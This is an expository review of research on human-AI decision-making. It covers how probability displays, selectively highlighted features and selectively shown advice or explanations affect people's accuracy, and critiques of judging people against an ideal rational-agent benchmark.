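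### Why the two studies disagree about coarsening

A coarser display made loan specialists more accurate but made no difference to fact-checkers. The main reason is probably that the two groups had different information. Loan specialists had nothing to add to the AI's score, so they lowered their expected accuracy whenever they went against it. Any display that made them choose the outcome the AI considered more likely more often would therefore have raised their expected accuracy. Fact-checkers could look things up, and when the AI displayed 57%, they were right 64% of the time. A message that got all of them to agree with the AI would have cut this to 57%.

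A further calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked which display would be best if the designer wanted people to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. For their fact-checkers, it was a yes-or-no message, as in the loan experiment. In both studies, then, a yes-or-no message was best for getting people to follow the AI, but the studies differ on whether following it was the right thing to do.

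Shared evidence also undermines V's assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the displayed number. Imagine someone who has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI is unsure and displays 50%, she is unsure too and is right half the time. If the AI is certain of every answer but the display pools equal numbers of yes and no cases, it also shows 50%, yet she already knows each answer and is always right. In the loan experiment, the AI had all the evidence that the participants had, whereas the fact-checkers' judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's once the truth was taken into account (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

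The displays also differed. Agarwal and colleagues showed a probability even when they pooled cases, to avoid any effect of wording. Dreyfuss and Hoong showed a sentence that began with yes or no, which points directly to an action and may be easier to obey than a number. The poor results with cutoffs of 30% and 70% do not rule this out, because a yes at 30% or a no at 70% is often bad advice. A condition that showed the average probability for cases above 50% and the average for cases below it would have separated the effects of pooling and wording.

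It is also unclear how far designers should adapt displays to individuals. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from participants' past decisions that moving 45% of participants to a different cutoff would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but they did not test this. Agarwal and colleagues also examined whether tailoring policies to their participants would help, and expected little gain.

A display designer first needs to know whether people are right more often than the AI when they overrule it. If they aren't, and the AI can't be given the decision, a cutoff is worth trying. If they are, showing the probability is safer. Neither study tested explanations, which could also separate the AI's new evidence from what the reader already has.

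### Choosing which facts to show

A designer can also select facts about the case and leave the conclusion to the reader. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies software that has access to all the features of a case and shows the reader at most *k* of them. A hiring manager, for example, might see five lines of a long application. The facts shown are correct even if the software that picked them is unreliable, which is an advantage over a written summary.

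The best choice of features to show depends on whether readers draw conclusions from what the software left out. If *I* is the set of features shown, a *naive* reader uses only the values of those features, so her belief is P(*X* | *X*_I). A *sophisticated* reader also takes into account that the software's rule picked this set, so her belief is P(*X* | *X*_I, rule picks *I*).

Suppose a minor test adds 0 or 1 to a patient's severity score, a major test adds 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The software can show only one result. It shows the major test if both tests are positive or both are negative, and the minor test if they differ. A sophisticated reader can always infer the hidden result. If she sees a positive minor test, she knows the major one is negative. A naive reader who sees the minor test doesn't make this inference and guesses that the major test adds 4.5,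 which gives a squared error of 20.25. Her average squared error under this rule is 10.25. If the software always showed the major test, her average would be 0.25.

Guo and Spiess show that a disclosure rule that is perfect for naive readers can cause an arbitrarily large loss for sophisticated readers, and vice versa. For example, a rule designed for naive readers may waste most of what a sophisticated reader could have inferred.

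The two kinds of reader also pose very different computing problems. For sophisticated readers, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if every feature is yes-or-no and the software can show only one. The meaning of each message depends on all the cases in which the software sends it, so the designer has to group all possible cases at once. Guo and Spiess prove the hardness result by showing that any method for finding the best rule would also solve a clustering problem known to be NP-hard.

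Naive readers interpret a feature the same way whatever the rule, so the software can handle each case separately. It tries every set of up to *k* features, predicts the reader's decision for each set, and keeps the best one. For a fixed *k*, the work grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With 43 features and *k* = 3, there are 13,288 sets to try. With *k* = 10 there are more than a billion, so Guo and Spiess use a *greedy* method, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step.

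When yes-or-no features are independent and the reader has to estimate all of them, it is best to show a naive reader the features with the most surprising values. Suppose there are many possible findings, each occurs in 10% of patients, and the software has room to show a tenth of them. If it shows the same findings for every patient, the average squared error is 0.081 per finding. If it shows the findings each patient has, the error falls to 0.009 for a naive reader, who still gives every unlisted finding a 10% chance. A sophisticated reader infers that the unlisted findings are absent, so her error is close to zero.

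A naive reader can be better off seeing less when features are correlated. Suppose a patient has the first of two conditions, the second, or neither, each with probability one third. If the patient has neither, showing the reader that the first is absent raises her probability of the second from one third to one half, which is further from the truth. Her total squared error across the two conditions rises from 0.22 to 0.25.

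Guo and Spiess tried the greedy method on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's market value and its 43 other characteristics. The table gives the reader's error for different numbers of visible characteristics, scaled so that the error is 1 when none are visible.

| Characteristics shown | Same ones for every home | Chosen for each home |
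|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing ten well-chosen characteristics worked better than showing all 43. When the software had no limit on the number but stopped once showing another would do harm, it typically showed 25, and the error fell to 0.13.

These results look better than anything a real system could achieve, because the software chose what to show using each home's true value, which a real system would not know. The software could pick facts that would lead the reader to the right price even when the full list would have misled her. A real system could aim instead for the best estimate that the same statistical model could make from the 43 characteristics. The simulated reader would reach that estimate exactly by seeing all 43, so showing her only ten could not do better. A real buyer might still prefer ten facts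 because her time is limited, but the simulated reader had no such limit.

A seller could use the same method to mislead a naive reader. By setting a higher target, the seller's software could lead her to overestimate the price while showing her only true facts.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly because sophisticated readers' inferences are fragile. In data generated from the statistical model of housing, a simulated sophisticated reader who saw three characteristics per home had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.28 for a naive one. On the real homes, which did not fit the model exactly, the sophisticated reader's error was 0.26, slightly worse than the naive reader's 0.25.

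## Showing advice or explanations only in some cases

A designer can also decide case by case whether to show advice or explanations. People who tend to follow bad advice may do better if they never see it.

Suppose the doctor follows the AI on 70% of the disputed scans, whether they are clear or blurred, and keeps her own answer when she sees no advice.

| Advice appears on | Clear scans correct | Blurred scans correct | Total |
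|---|---|---|---|
| No scans | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All scans | 37.2 | 16.8 | 54 |
| Clear scans only | 37.2 | 28 | 65.2 |

Showing the advice gains 0.42 correct answers per clear scan and loses 0.28 per blurred scan. The best rule is therefore to show advice only where it lowers her expected error and, if displays are limited, to start with the cases where it helps most. With a limit of 30 displays, the software should use all 30 on clear scans, and she would get 52.6 right. With a limit of 80, it should use only 60, one for each clear scan.

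In practice, software that gives its advice before the doctor answers must also show it on scans where the doctor and the AI agree, because it can't identify those scans in advance. If they disagree on 60 out of 300 clear scans, the software must show its answer on all 300 to gain the same 25.2 correct answers. The other 240 displays use up the budget without changing the doctor's answer. Software that waits for the doctor's answer can skip those scans.

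### The threshold rule and its guarantees

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, prove that a rule of this kind is optimal. Let r₀(*x*) be people's expected error on a case with features *x* when they see only the case, and r₁(*x*) their expected error when they also see the AI's support. The difference is the *realized value of disclosure*:

V(*x*) = r₀(*x*) − r₁(*x*)

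(The paper calls this the value of information, but unlike the value to an ideal agent, it can be negative.) If the software may show support in at most a share B of cases, the best policy is to show it whenever

V(*x*) ≥ max(0, *q*)

where *q* is the value that a share B of cases exceed. The proof is short. Each display lowers the total expected error by V(*x*), so the software should spend its budget on the largest positive values. The theorem assumes that cases don't tie. For the scans, where all clear ones have the same value, the software can break ties at random.

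Like behavioral value, V(*x*) is a causal effect, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing two groups of people. This differs from a drug trial in that the treatment acts on the doctor and not on the patient, whose disease is the same either way. Giacchetta and colleagues list five assumptions:

1. Among cases with the same features, whether people saw the support is unrelated to how well they would have done with or without it.
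2. Every type of case occurs both with and without support.
3. The recorded errors are the ones people make under the recorded condition.
4. A person's decision depends only on what she sees in that case, not on what she saw in others.
5. Both groups of people are representative of the future users.

Random assignment satisfies the first two assumptions, and also the fifth if the participants resemble the future users. The fourth is more doubtful because people may react to how often advice appears.

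A policy based on estimates can do worse than never showing anything, but only by a limited amount. If *e* is the root-mean-square error of the estimated values, *b* the share of cases in which the policy shows support and λ its threshold, the error rate rises by at most

√*b* × *e* − λ*b*

The estimated policy's error rate exceeds the best policy's by at most √(*b* + *b*\*) × *e*, where *b*\* is the share of cases in which the best policy shows support. Suppose both policies show support in 60% of cases, the threshold is zero and *e* is 0.1. The estimated policy then makes at most 7.7 more errors per hundred cases than showing nothing, and at most 11 more than the best policy. The actual increase can be smaller than these bounds. For example, if the software estimated the value on clear scans at 0.30 instead of 0.42, it would still show advice on exactly the right scans.

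To estimate V(*x*), Giacchetta and colleagues model people's errors separately for each possible true answer *y*:

r(*x*) = sum over *y* of P(*y* | *x*) × P(person is wrong | *x*, *y*)

Suppose advice reduces a doctor's missed cases from 50% of sick patients to 20%, but raises her false alarms from 5% of healthy patients to 15%. Advice then lowers her chance of error from 23% to 17% for a patient with a 40% chance of disease, but raises it from 14% to 16% for a patient with a 20% chance. The software should therefore show advice only when the chance of disease is above 25%.

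### Requested and unrequested help

Giacchetta and colleagues first tried the policy on existing decisions about 1,000 emails, which people had to classify as fraudulent or legitimate. People were right about 79% of the time without the AI's answer and 76% with it. When the policy chose which emails to show the answer on, up to a limit of 30%, accuracy was about 81%. A simpler policy that showed the answer where the AI was least certain never beat showing nothing, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the answer will help. On 1,200 distorted photographs, the AI's answer usually helped. Accuracy was 77% without the answer, 85% when it was shown on every image, and 86% at best with the policy.

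They then ran two user studies in which each participant classified 20 items. Some participants decided when to ask for help, while for others the policy determined when help appeared. Help was available on at most 6 or at most 14 items. It consisted of the AI's answer for emails and a list of likely categories for images.

| | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 272 | 273 |
| Accuracy when people asked for help | 83% | 77% |
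| Accuracy when the policy chose | 82% | 80% |
| Followed help they had asked for | 96% | 93% |
| Followed help the policy had chosen | 85% | 91% |

The policy was significantly better than people's own choices on images (p = 0.025) but not on emails. On emails, but not on images, people followed unrequested help significantly less often than help they had requested. If the AI's answer had replaced theirs whenever the policy showed it, accuracy on emails would have been 85%, so people probably lost some of the policy's benefit by rejecting good advice.

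It is less clear that people resent help they didn't ask for. Someone who asks about an email is presumably unsure about it, and so more willing to accept an answer. The gain on images is also hard to attribute to better choices by the policy, because the policy gave more help. With the larger budget, people asked for help on 6 images on average, while the policy provided it on 14. The instructions discouraged requests by saying that ties for a bonus would go to whoever had made fewer requests. The studies didn't include a group that got the same amount of help on random items, which would have separated these effects.

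### Advising when the person is likely to be wrong

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports the largest experiment on selective advice. In it, 1,096 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each judged how likely 50 defendants released before trial were to break the terms of their release. Participants first gave their own probability for each defendant. In some cases they then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

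Noti and Chen trained the advising policy on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. The policy used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first prediction, and showed the estimate when it was likely to be more accurate than the participant's prediction. It chose correctly in 74% of cases. The last condition in the table used the true outcome to make every choice correctly, which no real system could do. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the absolute error.

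| Advice appeared | Quadratic score | Linear score | First prediction at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | 52.5% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 56.8% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 58.0% |
| When the policy chose | 0.781 | 0.622 | 62.5% |
| When the algorithm was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.653 | 60.6% |

People scored higher on both measures when the policy decided when to show advice than when they always saw it, though the policy showed advice in only 37% of cases. The gain was small on the quadratic score, which is the fairer measure because the linear score rewards exaggerated probabilities. People helped by the policy outscored the algorithm alone only on the linear score, where the algorithm scored about 0.60, compared with about 0.80 on the quadratic score.

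The policy also changed the mix of mistakes people made. If a prediction above 30% counts as high risk, they wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court mainly concerned about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

People paid more attention to advice when it was rare. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it exactly, its average influence was 0.32 when it always appeared and 0.77 when it appeared at random. Among people who got advice at random, those who happened to get less responded more strongly to it.

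With well-chosen advice, people's first predictions also improved over time relative to the algorithm's, and the software then advised them less often. But Noti and Chen found only a weak improvement relative to the true outcomes, so this is limited evidence of learning. A clearer drawback of constant advice was that people began to imitate the algorithm, which never predicted a risk of zero. People working alone predicted zero in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual in those cases. Under constant advice they almost stopped predicting zero, but under the selective policy they still did so in 11% of cases.

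### Training the model for the team

An older idea is to change the model instead of the display. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts the AI's answer or does the task herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β, and doing the task herself costs λ. If she is right with probability *a*, she should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

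*a* − λ / (1 + β)

With *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, this threshold is 75%. Below it she redoes the work, so it doesn't matter whether the AI was right. A model that is less accurate overall could therefore be more useful if it is more accurate on the cases where she relies on it.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the team's expected payoff under these assumptions. On an artificial dataset, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the team's actual payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.65. But on all four real datasets, the actual payoff fell, even where the expected payoff rose. The training objective gave more credit for a right answer at 100% confidence than for one at 80%, although the person would accept both and earn the same payoff. The study also simulated people with a formula that always followed the threshold. The later experiments address this weakness by measuring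 how real participants respond.

### What silence conveys

If advice appears only on clear scans, the doctor can infer from its absence that a scan is blurred. A doctor who knew this rule and the AI's track record would follow the advice every time it appeared and get 76 scans right instead of 65.2, even if she couldn't judge image quality herself.

Showing advice selectively can even reveal the outcome. Suppose a participant in Noti and Chen's perfect-choice condition said 30% and then saw an estimate of 40%. Advice appeared only when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own answer, so the defendant must have broken the terms, and the participant should have answered 100%. Anyone who knew the rule could have reasoned this way and been exactly right whenever advice appeared. The score of 0.825 shows that participants were far from doing this.

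People may also read something into silence that isn't there. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the AI gave a separate score for each. One group saw every score. For the other, the software hid all the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the software had reason to hide the score:

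| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when the wrong scores were visible. The clinicians seem to have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, though each had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition in such cases. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may also have contributed.

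An ideal agent might have drawn the opposite conclusion. Most hidden scores were wrong, so if the AI's errors were mainly missed diseases, a hidden score would be evidence that the patient was ill. The correct inference depends on which mistakes the AI tends to make, and a message that the model "defers" doesn't include that information.

Withholding advice can also affect whether people accept later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. Some were told that the AI would advise only when this was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. People who rated themselves as financially expert accepted this advice 53% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38% if it had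 not. The others accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers attribute the experts' response to having less advice to weigh up, but in their own analysis this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The comparison group also got odd advice. In cases where the other group got no advice, the AI urged people in the comparison group who had already chosen well to switch to an equally good option. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements had put the experts off, but a comparison with ordinary advice would have been more convincing.

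These results create a problem for the threshold rule. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated r₀ for emails from people who had no AI, but participants in the user study who got no help saw a message that "assistance is not required". Some may have taken this to mean that their first impression was right. The scarcity effect also conflicts with the assumption that each decision depends only on what the person sees in that case. A hospital could reduce both problems by collecting its data from doctors who already use the selective system and switching a small share of displays on or off at random.

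### From advice to explanations

The threshold rule applies unchanged to explanations. In the earlier example, Doctor B's explanation made her follow the AI on 90% of both clear and blurred scans, and she got 58 right. If she saw the AI's answer and explanation only on the clear scans, she would get 44.4 of those and 28 of the others right, for a total of 72.4. An explanation that merely persuades can therefore improve decisions if the software picks the right cases, since the software then distinguishes between cases for her. A hospital that trusted the software to do this could let the AI decide the clear scans itself, leave the others to her, and get 76 right.

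However, the evidence is mostly about advice rather than explanations. The email, image, defendant and hospital experiments showed people answers, lists of categories or scores. The finance experiment included explanations, but the AI withheld explanations and recommendations together, at random, so the experiment can't show whether choosing the cases well would help. The adaptive highlights for beer and book reviews varied from case to case, but they were no better than showing the AI's confidence alone.

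Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, come closer with a system called TeamRules. Its advice consists of simple if-then rules, so each recommendation carries its own explanation. If all errors are equally costly, the system contradicts a person only when

P(she accepts) × [P(advice is right) − P(she is right)] > α

where α is the cost of the time she spends resolving the disagreement, measured in errors. For the clear scans, the left side is 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42, the same figure as before. If resolving each disagreement cost as much as half an error, the system should stay silent even there.

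TeamRules also takes this cost into account when it learns its rules, so it can prefer a rule that a particular expert is likely to accept. In simulations, such advisers either added more value than the alternatives or at least avoided making the expert worse off. But the simulated experts accepted advice according to a formula based on their own confidence and the AI's. The formula ignored the rule's content, so the simulations can't show whether seeing the reason for a recommendation helps anyone judge it.

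## Where the rational-agent standard stops being a fair measure

A doctor who follows the AI on every disputed scan gets 60 right, 16 fewer than the ideal agent. If a hospital treats the ideal agent's 76 as a ceiling, it can conclude that better use of image quality could add up to 16 correct answers. Using the same benchmark as a standard of conduct implies that the doctor did her job badly, which is a much stronger claim and easy to make by accident. Guo and colleagues, for example, introduce the benchmark as an upper bound on anyone's expected score in an experiment, but they also define over-reliance as following the AI more often than the ideal agent does. By that definition the doctor over-relies on the AI, even if nobody told her that it does badly on blurred scans.

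### What the doctor could have known

A doctor who knows only that the AI is right in 60% of all disputes can't expect to get more than 60 of 100 disputed scans right, while the ideal agent, who knows the AI's record on each kind of scan, gets 76. A doctor with some experience would fall somewhere in between. Suppose she has seen how five disputes over clear scans and five over blurred ones turned out, and has no other opinion about the AI. For each kind of scan, she should follow whoever was right more often. There is a 16% chance that the AI was right in at least three of the five blurred disputes, in which case she would reasonably follow it on all blurred scans. Averaged over the samples she might have seen, her policy gets 71.3 scans right, which is the most anyone with her experience could expect.

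Hullman and colleagues accept most of this objection, since they compare participants with an agent who knows only what the experiment taught the participants. Researchers who rely on participants' background knowledge instead are also testing whether that knowledge matches the study's data. Even detailed instructions can mislead. In some of the studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed, researchers told participants the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different, so an ideal agent who believed the instructions could have made mistakes too.

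### Limited minds and familiar surroundings

Some critics think an ideal Bayesian is the wrong model for anyone with limited time and memory, however good the instructions are. *Resource rationality*, which includes the theory of rational inattention, judges people by the best they could do given the effort thinking takes. Suppose judging the quality of a scan takes effort worth 0.2 points. Knowing the quality gains only 0.16 points per scan on average, so the doctor should not bother, and she can't be faulted for scoring 60. If the effort were worth 0.1 points, she should judge the quality, and 60 would be a poor score.

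The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued for *ecological rationality*, the idea that a rule of thumb should be judged by how well it works where people use it. If the AI at the doctor's hospital is usually right when the two disagree, on blurred scans as well as clear ones, always following it is a good habit there. The same habit could perform badly in an experiment with different scans, but that would give her no reason to drop it at work.

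Hullman and colleagues reply that they use the ideal agent as a fixed reference point and don't expect people to behave like it. They ask anyone who prefers another standard to justify it as rigorously. This is a good defence of the benchmark as a ceiling, but it doesn't show that people who fall short are at fault. They also say that alternatives rarely have foundations as solid as those of statistical decision theory. This seems to dismiss resource rationality too quickly, since it can use the same expected payoffs and subtract a penalty for mental effort.

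The main weakness of resource rationality is that a researcher who picks the cost of effort after seeing the results can excuse almost any score. She needs to measure that cost separately, for instance by finding out how much she must pay people to inspect each scan. Ecological rationality has a similar problem, because almost any habit suits some environment. Anyone defending the doctor's habit should have to show that the hospital's AI is usually right when it and the doctor disagree.

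### Whose payoffs?

The scan example gives one point for each correct answer, but a doctor may consider some errors worse than others. Suppose that in all 100 disputes the doctor sees a disease and the AI doesn't. The chance of disease is then 20% on the clear scans and 70% on the blurred ones. If she thinks missing a disease is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, she should keep her own answer every time. She gets 40 right and looks stubborn, although an ideal agent with her priorities would do the same.

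Researchers can tell participants in an experiment how they will be scored, but the scoring rule may leave out what the researchers wanted to study. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on election forecasts in which participants earn 25 cents whenever their assigned candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and has no effect on the result, so no choice is better than any other. Charging for each vote would make not voting the better choice, and an ideal agent would never vote. The share of participants who voted would then measure how confused they were, even though people in real elections may vote because they want to be good citizens. Hullman concedes that the choice of decision problem remains subjective.

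Advice can also change the payoffs of the person who receives it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who chooses between a safe action, such as ordering a test, and a risky one, such as skipping it. Unnecessary caution costs *c*₁ and a risk that turns out badly costs *c*₂. If the AI recommended the safe action, a person who took the risk and was wrong suffers an additional loss Δ. She therefore takes the risk only if

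P(bad outcome) ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

Suppose an unnecessary biopsy carries a loss of 1 point and a missed disease a loss of 4. A physician with no additional loss skips the biopsy when the chance of disease is at most 20%. If her additional loss, Δ, is 5, she skips it only when the chance is at most 10%. A patient whose chance of disease is 15% given the AI's recommendation then gets a biopsy that protects the physician more than the patient.

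The same thing can happen with the disputed scans. Suppose the doctor loses one point for every mistake, and Δ more if she made the mistake by going against the AI's advice. On a blurred scan, she expects to lose 0.7 points by following the AI and 0.3(1 + Δ) by keeping her own answer. Once Δ exceeds 4/3, she follows the AI on every scan, and her score falls from 76 to 60. She gets 12 of the blurred scans right, but would have gotten 28 right without the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible recommendation policy is worse than giving no advice.

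McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the additional loss, Δ. One is institutional, since a doctor who departs from standard practice and harms a patient is easier to sue. The other is loss aversion. If people compare their results with those the recommended action would have produced, and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, then Δ is λ − 1 times the ordinary loss from the mistake. They do not test the model on data, though they cite a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

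If asked, this doctor would correctly say that the AI has a 30% chance of being right, and then follow it anyway. She may only be avoiding a lawsuit, though researchers would normally conclude that she had failed to act on her beliefs. A better explanation wouldn't help her, but different liability rules might, as might an AI that sometimes outputs "don't know". McLaughlin and Spiess show that if such a neutral message carries no additional loss, some policy does at least as well as the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The ceiling of 76 is still useful here because patients do lose 16 correct diagnoses.

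### Outcomes that nobody records

Researchers need to know the right answer in past cases to calculate a benchmark, and earlier decisions often determine which answers they can see. In the biopsy example, 28 of every 100 patients have a shadow on the radiograph, and the physician orders biopsies for them. Of these, 21 have the disease. The other 72 patients don't get biopsies, though 9 of them also have the disease.

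Suppose an AI flags exactly those nine patients. If the hospital's records count everyone without a positive biopsy as healthy, the AI appears to have raised nine false alarms, and a physician who ignored it appears to have made no mistakes. If researchers drop the patients who had no biopsy, all nine disappear from the data. Only longer follow-up, or biopsies for a random sample of the patients who would otherwise not get one, would show that the AI was right.

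Successful treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. In a comment on a blog post by Jessica Hullman, a reader who had studied clinical deterioration pointed out that patients who respond to treatment never show the outcome that a model predicted.

Courts have the same problem, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. After hearing them in court, a judge releases 60, of whom police re-arrest 12, and jails 40, of whom police would have re-arrested 20. The records show a risk of 20% because they cover only the released defendants, but the true average is 32%. If defendants should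 be released when their risk is below 25%, an agent that learned from the records would release all 100, and the judge would look needlessly harsh by comparison. But she used information that the files lacked, so she can do better than the estimated benchmark.

Re-arrest is also a poor measure of crime. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch 75% of reoffenders in one and 37.5% in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 15% and 7.5%. An ideal agent predicting re-arrest would be right to treat the two groups differently, even though a judge who cared about crime should treat them the same because they reoffend at the same rate.

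An experiment can still fairly ask people to predict re-arrest, as long as they know that is the question. But people who predict it badly would not necessarily make bad decisions about release. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how a prediction tool changes decisions and outcomes after an institution adopts it. They cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Such a trial doesn't require a right answer for each decision, but it doesn't show how much more the programme could have achieved.

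### Learning takes time

A display that leads to the best decisions today can keep people from getting better at deciding. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study software that chooses which test results a doctor sees. The results are independent and on a common scale, and the true risk is a weighted sum of them, but the doctor uses her own weights. If a test's true weight is *a* and hers is *h*, hiding the test adds *a*² to her expected squared error and showing it adds (*a* − *h*)². Showing a test therefore helps today only if her weight has the right sign and is less than twice the true one.

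| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the software should show tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than showing none (0.14), because the doctor overreacts to test 1, the most informative of the three.

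Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the software shows all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. After three patients, her total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with two.

Noti and colleagues multiply the error for each later patient by another factor of δ, which can stand for impatience or for the chance that the doctor will see another patient. In this example, showing test 1 is the better choice if δ is above 0.64. If the doctor learns more slowly, so that the error in the weight halves with each use, δ has to be above about 0.70. In general, the higher δ is and the faster the doctor learns, the more informative the tests the software should show. Noti and colleagues also prove that showing the same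 set of tests every time is always among the best plans, so the software doesn't need to begin with easy tests and add harder ones later.

The theorem assumes that the software has both the true weights and the doctor's. It also assumes that the doctor gets closer to the truth every time she uses a test, without specifying what feedback teaches her. A doctor who never finds out which of her patients were ill may not improve this way. In Noti and Chen's defendant experiment, the only feedback was the algorithm's estimate, so participants could learn to agree with it without learning much about defendants.

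Short experiments may therefore favour the wrong display. If each doctor saw only two patients, the display with tests 2 and 3 would score higher, although the display with all three tests is better for anyone who stays in the job. Decision theory can easily handle this objection by scoring the whole series of decisions instead of each one separately.

### Explanations for other purposes

People also want explanations so that they can challenge decisions, hold someone responsible or be treated with respect. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2023) proposes classifying explanation methods by what they explain, to whom, how and for what goal. On this account, a method is good if it suits its goal. This fits well with Jessica Hullman and her co-authors' demand that anyone proposing a new explanation method name a task it improves and say how people would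 use it.

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, objects that Buchholz describes only the immediate aim, which is to explain some aspect of a model to someone. The ultimate aim depends on the setting and may have nothing to do with explanation. Boge cites a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk. They could not ask about the robot, and all but one person chose the human. An explanation that persuaded patients to choose the robot would save lives, even if it told them nothing useful about how the robot works. But the same explanation could also persuade them to choose a worse robot.

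Contesting a decision is easy to model as a decision problem. Suppose a lender rejects 100 applicants, 10 of them because of errors in their files. Appealing subtracts 2 points from an applicant's score, and succeeding adds 10. Without further information, an appeal loses 1 point on average, so nobody appeals. If the lender lists the data it used, the ten applicants spot the errors, appeal and gain 8 points each. Even an ideal agent would benefit from this explanation, because applicants can't otherwise see their files. Advice on how to get a better decision next time can be modeled in much the same way, since the applicant has to choose what to change.

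The rational-agent standard fits accountability less well. Boge discusses a hiring system that ranks a Black woman last, possibly because of her race and gender. If a manager sees an explanation that reveals this and rejects her anyway, he is responsible for the decision in a way he might not have been otherwise. A court can treat the explanation as an ordinary signal, as evidence of what he knew. But the explanation also helped make him responsible, so showing it changed the state, which in a decision problem is already fixed when the signal arrives.

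Respect is even harder to measure by the rational-agent standard. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people subject to hierarchical institutions they did not choose have a right to explanations, because they need them to stand up for their own interests. Much of this argument concerns what people can do with an explanation, so decision theory can at least partly describe it. But someone might think a defendant is owed reasons even if he has no appeal and nothing left to decide, in which case the value of information is zero by definition. A researcher could add points for giving reasons, but she would only be recording a moral judgment she had already made.

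Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that they don't in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that automated systems can hardly provide what supporters of the right want, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that current methods don't reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. If that is right, a saliency map can't fulfil a duty to give reasons, even if it improves decisions.
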